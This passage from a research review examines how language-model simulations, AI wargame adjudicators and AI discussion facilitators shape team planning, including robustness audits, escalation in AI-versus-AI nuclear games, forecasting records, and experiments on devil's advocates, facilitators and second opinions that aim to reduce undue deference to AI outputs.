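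The researchers turned these tests into a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It separates changes to how a prompt presents the same facts from changes to the simulated situation. If the northwest exit lost its advantage when the planners' researchers rewrote the personas as bullet points, the advantage would have come from the prompt's format. A loss of advantage when fewer families attended, however, would help the team decide when to open the exit. Ye and colleagues want the most thorough checks for simulations that evaluate policies, and lighter ones for those that only suggest ideas.

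Audit results can also be unstable. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2's simulated people more posts significantly increased how much they divided by opinion, but changing how often they were active did not. The October paper reports the opposite for both settings, perhaps because the researchers compared different values. Neither paper compared the simulations with human players, so the audits can't show whether 98% or 23% is closer to how people would behave.

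### Simulated stakeholders who agree too easily

Policy teams may also use models to find out how groups with different values would judge a proposal. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 simulated deliberations. In each, three AI agents each argued for one policy option. Seven others read the debate and ranked the options without seeing each other's answers. Sela prompted each of the seven to put a particular value first, such as security, efficiency or simplicity.

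When one small model, Mistral-7B, played every role, the agents tended to agree despite their different values. Sela measured this with first-choice concentration, which is 14% when three of the seven agents share the most popular first choice and 100% when all seven do. In a case about child welfare, the average was 70.9%, or about 5.6 of the seven agents. Giving most roles different models of similar size lowered it to 46.1%, or about 4.5 agents.

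The agreement in the child-welfare case may have been partly reasonable. The favoured option gave families small caseloads and frequent home visits, while one alternative was standard practice with large caseloads, so people with different values might also have preferred the favoured option. It won all 25 deliberations that used one model and 32 of the 35 that used several, although mixing models added dissent.

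Mixing models mattered more in a case about housing, where no option was obviously better. Building public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations with Mistral-7B alone, but only 12 of 35 with several models, where rent control won 15. A team that had used only Mistral-7B could have reported that people with many different values supported public housing, when the result depended heavily on the choice of model. Repeating the deliberation would usually have given the same misleading result. The agreement among several agents could also have been especially persuasive, as it was when AIs were unanimous in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

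Running agents on different models doesn't necessarily produce the disagreements that real groups would have. Three of the seven agents had the same instruction to put security first, but behaved differently because they ran on different models. One consistently chose established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. A reader would see a disagreement between stakeholders, although part of it came from differences between the models.

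Sela had a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate how well each agent's reasoning followed from its assigned value. When two agents had values that should conflict, both reasoned faithfully only about half the time (55% in the child-welfare case and 45% in the housing case). Giving more weight to the faithful agents reduced concentration in the child-welfare case but slightly increased it in the housing case, where the most faithful agents mostly favoured deregulation.

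Sela recommends mixing models by default, which seems sensible for finding objections that one model would miss. But the study included no human stakeholders, so mixing models would be a poor way to estimate how many real people hold those objections. The study also compared the mixture with only one of the models, and a different one might have produced less agreement among its agents. All the agents ran on small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger models may keep to their assigned values better.

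### Rulings that change on a second run

In an AI-run wargame, the outcome depends on the adjudicator as well as the players. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, re-judged 378 actions from nine scripted games about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. Each player stated the odds that an action would work, the adjudicator turned those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only how the adjudicator worked.

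In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2 for the strength of the player's arguments, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was not required to follow the rulebook, it set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

The AI adjudicators were much less consistent when they had more freedom. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could only adjust the rulebook's numbers, rerunning the same model changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When they set the numbers themselves, rerunning the same model changed 14% to 16%. The share of outcomes that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher when one model replaced the other than when the same model was rerun, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

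Such rates add up over a game, and a staff that plays it once sees only one of the possible versions. If ten rulings matter, each has a 15% chance of changing, and the changes are assumed to be independent, at least one ruling will change in about 80% of repeats (1 − 0.85¹⁰). With a 3% chance for each ruling, the figure is about 26%.

The overall success rate can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. Panel members never used the option to answer "not sure" in 1,511 rulings, so it did not help identify the reversed outcomes. Wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's either.

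Some conclusions were much more robust than others. One finding of the original exercise was that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents. That finding depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every method, although it failed in one game when Epstein repeated a run. Another finding, that the next generation of agents would take up their predecessors' work, depended on only 15 rulings. It appeared in six to nine of the nine games, depending on the adjudicator, and the number changed every time Epstein reran the same adjudicator. A staff could count how many rulings a simulated blockade's failure depended on before briefing a commander on why it failed.

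Epstein measured whether the rulebook's answers were consistent, but not whether they were accurate. The rulebook gives the same answer every time, but it bases that answer on odds the players claim for themselves, so it could be consistently too generous. Human umpires may change their minds when they judge the same action twice, but the study did not test any human umpires. Because the players followed a script, the study also can't show how changing one ruling would affect what they did next. Epstein belongs to the project that built the exercise, and an independent test on another game would make the results more convincing.

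### What wargames between AIs can show

In 2026, two pairs of analysts debated the value of such games in *War on the Rocks*, an online national security publication. They were responding partly to simulated nuclear crises run by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played each other and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that these games provide data about language models, not people. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without people lacks what it was meant to study. Human players bring professional habits, loyalties and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview, and they explain their reasoning afterwards.

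Part of the reason models escalate may be what people publish. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record would miss them.

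League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the design of the games may be responsible for the escalation. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries had a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also propose any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge they can't tell which difference mattered.

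Both explanations could be true. A goal might lead to escalation because the texts a model learned from often describe countries pursuing goals through threats. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose moves. That would show how much the game's design matters, but not why the model responds to it that way.

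Planners should take the design explanation seriously even before anyone tests it properly. Someone who asks how a crisis would unfold if a rival government were determined to win has already assumed that the government is determined. Colleagues who read only the finished scenario could mistake the resulting escalation for a finding about that government.

The two sides agree that games between AIs reveal more about AIs than about how people would fight. League and Dawson still consider the games worth playing, because people may make future decisions with AI, and a government would benefit from knowing what advice its own and its rivals' systems tend to give. This is a good reason to study how models behave in a crisis, but it doesn't justify using them to predict what a foreign cabinet would do without AI.

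They also warn that repeated runs of one model share its biases. In some of their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. A thousand such runs would have made the invasion look certain, even though the model may only have been repeating history.

Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, suggest an opponent's responses, help umpires and analyse players' discussions afterwards. These uses keep people in charge of the decisions, but they don't remove the bias the two analysts describe. If a model has learned to exaggerate nuclear resolve, it could also do so when it writes a crisis for human players or advises an umpire. Players would then be giving real reactions to a distorted situation.

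### Why a good forecasting record is not enough

Some deference to AI is clearly warranted, and the best reason for it is a record of being right. Forecasting can provide one. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If a model has scored better than a team over many questions, the team has good reason to defer to it on the next similar one, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. The record needs to be long, because a model that has been right on 16 of 20 questions could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

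A model could win a forecasting tournament and still write a misleading scenario. Somebody else chooses the questions in a tournament, so the model isn't penalised for failing to think of an important factor itself. For example, it might estimate very well whether crane operators will strike before March, but to write a useful scenario it would have to recognise that the crane operators matter.

Many of a scenario's claims are also never tested, because the events they depend on don't happen. Forecasting tournaments can include conditional questions, but these aren't scored if the condition isn't met.

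A model's forecasting record also does not carry over to simulations built with it. GPT-5.2 produced both the 98% and the 23% cooperation rates because the researchers had written the personas differently, so a team could not use the model's record on other questions to decide which rate to believe. To know how far to trust a simulation, a team would need a record for that whole simulation, including its prompts and rules, on events like the one the team is planning for.

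A team can still turn parts of a scenario into forecasts. If a scenario has the crane operators voting in January and the port operator making an offer in February, the team can write down the probability of each event beforehand and score these forecasts afterwards. Good scores would be a reason to give more weight to the scenario's next few steps. They would be much weaker evidence about its ending, and no evidence about the second port if the scenario had left it out.

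## Tests of ways to reduce unwarranted deference

A team that can't tell in advance how far to trust a scenario can still change how it discusses it. A good remedy leads people to follow fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones. Researchers have tested several remedies, including challengers, facilitators and second opinions, but most of the experiments didn't measure both effects, and none gave people a scenario to discuss.

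### Arguing against the AI or against the group

A devil's advocate argues against a position so that others have to defend it. People in this role often argue without conviction and may worry about how colleagues will treat them afterwards. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so it might do the job better.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested an LLM-powered devil's advocate in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). In their 2023 experiment, groups had followed wrong AI predictions more often than individuals did. In the 2024 experiment, 350 people in 120 groups of two or three predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a program called RiskComp. Each person made a private prediction before seeing RiskComp's. The group then discussed the case by text, and the majority of members' final answers became its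 decision.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo played four versions of a devil's advocate. Two argued against RiskComp's prediction, and two argued against the view that most of the group held at first. Each pair had a static version, which posted only three short criticisms, and an interactive version, which replied whenever someone gave a reason for the position it opposed. Some groups had no devil's advocate.

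Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the interactive one that argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), probably no more than about 7 percentage points. With four comparisons, one result this close to the 5% threshold could be due to chance. Versions that challenged RiskComp did slightly better than versions that challenged the majority, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064).

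None of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is the error a devil's advocate is supposed to prevent. Groups with the interactive versions overrelied on it slightly less than groups with the static ones (p = 0.063). There was no sign that constant objections made groups reject good advice. Groups with the static critic of RiskComp followed its correct predictions slightly more often than groups without a critic (p = 0.062), perhaps because answering objections to a prediction made people more confident in it.

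The critic improved the group's accuracy mainly on cases where RiskComp was more reliable. The researchers had trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants who had fewer than ten previous adult offences, and it was right on only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. GPT-3.5-turbo had RiskComp's predictions but no information about what was missing from RiskComp's training data, and the participants didn't know either. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the critic that information in future.

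The interactive critic of RiskComp also made the work less pleasant. Its groups wrote about 200 more words, and their members rated the usefulness of teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. They also rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did, although their groups were the most accurate. A manager who relied on this feedback would probably have dropped the critic, even though it was the only version that seemed to work.

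### When the person who disagrees is junior

A planner may accept a scenario because her director likes it, whatever she thinks of the AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this pressure in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors were told that they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group held two discussions, one to choose an employee to promote and one to choose a contractor to hire. The instructions drew the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. In one of the discussions, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument after every eight messages.

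Seniors and juniors were both more satisfied when GPT-4o took part, and average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7. Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only 12 juniors this could easily be due to chance. One junior said the agent made disagreeing feel less lonely, while a senior said they ignored it more as the discussion went on. The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether decisions improved. It also didn't test whether people resist an AI's recommendation, because the AI didn't make one.

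*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) later reported on 24 groups. These probably include the original 12, because both papers give identical scores for the juniors' psychological safety with the agent and share some interview remarks. The newer results therefore extend the first study more than they independently confirm it.

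In the added groups, the junior could privately send GPT-4o an objection, which GPT-4o reworded and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but it made them feel less psychologically safe (3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 in discussions without AI), and they felt they had less influence. Some seniors said they had discounted the messages because they came from an AI. A junior could therefore see colleagues dismiss her argument and be unable to defend it as her own.

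Across the study, groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time. An agent that voices dissent may make a junior planner more comfortable without giving her more say over the decision.

### Getting private knowledge into the discussion

A facilitator doesn't need to know the right answer to ask group members for facts that only they hold. Two large experiments tested language models as facilitators in hidden-profile tasks. The groups received no AI recommendation, so the experiments show whether a model can help a group use its own knowledge, but test deference only indirectly.

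In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The 30 facts together favoured Eldoron, but the facts each person received favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, and others saw a short message asking them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o, with no facts about the cities.

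| | No help | Short message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added at least one new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| A simple count of the facts mentioned would have favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. GPT-4o also prompted quiet members by name to contribute more often than human facilitators did. But these groups did not make better decisions. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

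In at least 40% of the groups with GPT-4o, members mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron but still chose another city. Across all the groups, facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, predicted the final choice almost twice as strongly as facts about Eldoron did. Discussing the relevant facts was evidently not enough to change a shared first impression. Participants also found GPT-4o more distracting than a human facilitator, probably because its messages averaged 79 words and the humans' averaged nine.

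*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from 138 groups of three, who chose among three candidates for a university post. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person saw only six of the ten ratings for each candidate. Everyone made a private choice before the discussion. GPT-5 could read the chat but not the ratings, and it contributed only when it judged that a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate's objection would help. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

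All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without facilitation (32.6%), compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) both with a shared facilitator and with private facilitation. Six facts about the best candidate were each known to only one member. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 of these facts on average, and groups without facilitation mentioned 1.7. Groups with private facilitation mentioned 1.9, which was not significantly more than groups without facilitation. They still chose the best candidate as often as groups with a shared facilitator, so bringing out more of these facts can't fully explain the improvement. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private messages may have helped people use what they had heard.

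Part of the gain may simply be greater agreement. A group counted as successful only if its choice was unanimous, and facilitation more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Some groups may have needed help only to persuade one last member. The same help could harm a team that is converging on a mistaken reading of a scenario.

The two experiments differed in their models, their rules for intervening and the difficulty of their tasks, so it is unclear why only one improved decisions. A difference especially relevant to planning teams is that members in the hiring task had information pointing to different candidates, which gave them something to argue about, while everyone in the city task began with the same wrong favourite. Planners might do the same after watching one persuasive replay. If this difference explains the results, facilitation will help least when team members have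 already formed the same first impression from a shared scenario.

### Early facts and early conclusions

In *It Depends on the Timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023), teams worked on a new product, and each member had different information. A chatbot shared information critical to the decision in either the first or the second half of the discussion. Teams that received it early made better decisions, which seems to contradict the common advice to think before consulting an AI.

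In *Early Chatbot Assistance Can Enhance Team Decision-Making by Promoting Cognitive Diversity*, Gurkan and Yan found that teams with early chatbot help shared more varied information and did more to combine it. This makes sense if the chatbot supplied a missing fact and left the team to work out what it meant. A fact supplied early can remind someone of a related one while there is still time to use both.

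Giving teams a conclusion early can have a different effect. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. It reports that early advice also improved decisions, because teams adopted it more readily, but that these teams put less effort into working out together how the problem's different factors affected the outcome.

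Adopting advice more readily helps only when the advice is better than the team's own judgement. Suppose a team would be right 60% of the time alone, and adopts advice, whether right or wrong, 70% of the time if it comes early and 40% of the time if it comes late. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the team will be right 74% of the time with early advice and 68% with late advice. If the advice is right only 40% of the time, the team will be right 46% of the time with early advice and 52% with late advice. The loss from early advice may be greater in practice, because a team that has skipped the joint reasoning is less prepared to notice that the advice is wrong.

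The two recommendations about timing are therefore compatible if a team receives missing facts early and conclusions only after its members have formed their own views. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments did not compare facts with conclusions on the same task. It would also be hard to apply to an unedited generated scenario, which usually presents facts and the model's conclusions in the same tone.

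### Second opinions

People who trust one adviser too much might be more careful if they had a second. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with people working alone to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave an answer for each review, and some participants also saw a second opinion. In two experiments with 428 and 516 people, those who always saw a second opinion followed the AI's wrong answers less often, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Accuracy did not change significantly, and in the first experiment people took longer to decide.

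It made no difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from another person or another AI. In the first experiment, people's behaviour changed more when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. Much of this disagreement was unhelpful because it occurred on reviews the AI had judged correctly.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Overall, this group again relied less on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Those who asked at least once were less likely to follow wrong answers and did not reject more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. The researchers compared them with similar participants without this option, but people who choose to ask may already be better at noticing when they need help.

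### Applying the remedies to a scenario session

Combining these remedies into a meeting about a scenario requires a lot of inference. Four steps seem worth trying.

**Written individual judgements.** Before the stadium planners watch a replay, each could write down which exit she would open, why, and what would change her mind. This should weaken anchoring and preserve some of the disagreement that the hiring groups had. The *WhatIf* planners worked alone with a simulation before they met, but the effect of doing so is unknown. The Army War College's advice to think before prompting is also untested. Chiang and colleagues and Córdova and colleagues asked for private judgements in every condition, so their studies can't show the effect either.

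The main drawback, apart from the time required, is that people may cling to what they have written. Lu and colleagues note that measures that force people to think harder about an AI's recommendation can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The planners should also write separately, because agreeing on a joint answer first could make them discount the simulation, as the pairs in Minson and Mueller's study discounted advice.

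**Several differing scenarios.** Foresight offices often use sets of scenarios, but the evidence that a second view reduces deference comes from film reviews and other short tasks, so applying it to scenarios is an inference. The film reviews also give a reason for caution, because a conflicting scenario could make the team trust both less. It would be more useful for the scenarios to differ in one assumption that matters. For example, simulated relatives could look for each other before leaving in one replay and run at once in another. If the northwest exit does best in both, its advantage doesn't depend on that assumption. If it does best in only one, the planners need to find out how relatives are likely to behave.

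**A named challenger** should question the scenario throughout the meeting, not just at the start. The reason to question the scenario instead of the majority's opinion comes from the RiskComp experiment, which gave weak evidence and used a language model as the challenger. No experiment described here tested whether a team defers less when a human or AI challenges a generated scenario.

A human challenger has some advantages, such as being able to phone the facilities manager. But she needs the prompt, the background documents and any known limits of the model, so that she isn't as badly informed as GPT-3.5-turbo was about RiskComp. Ideally, her promotion does not depend on whoever commissioned the scenario. Having an AI anonymously post a junior planner's objections seems unwise after the experience of the Korean groups. The team should expect the meeting to be less enjoyable, and judge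 the challenger by the problems she finds.

**A record of what the model left out.** This step is entirely an inference. Before they see the scenario, team members could record the people, places and events they think matter along with their first judgements, then mark which are missing from the scenario. The stadium planners might have noticed the missing families if they had written down who attends a graduation before they saw the early simulation.

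Listing omissions is not enough, as shown by the groups that discussed Eldoron's advantages and then chose Myloria. The team should also write beside each omission whether it could change the decision and who will check. These notes could then go into the kind of disclosure report that Luo and colleagues propose for simulations. In the invented stadium case, the team would write the police liaison's name next to "ambulances queue outside the northwest exit" and wait for her answer before choosing an exit.
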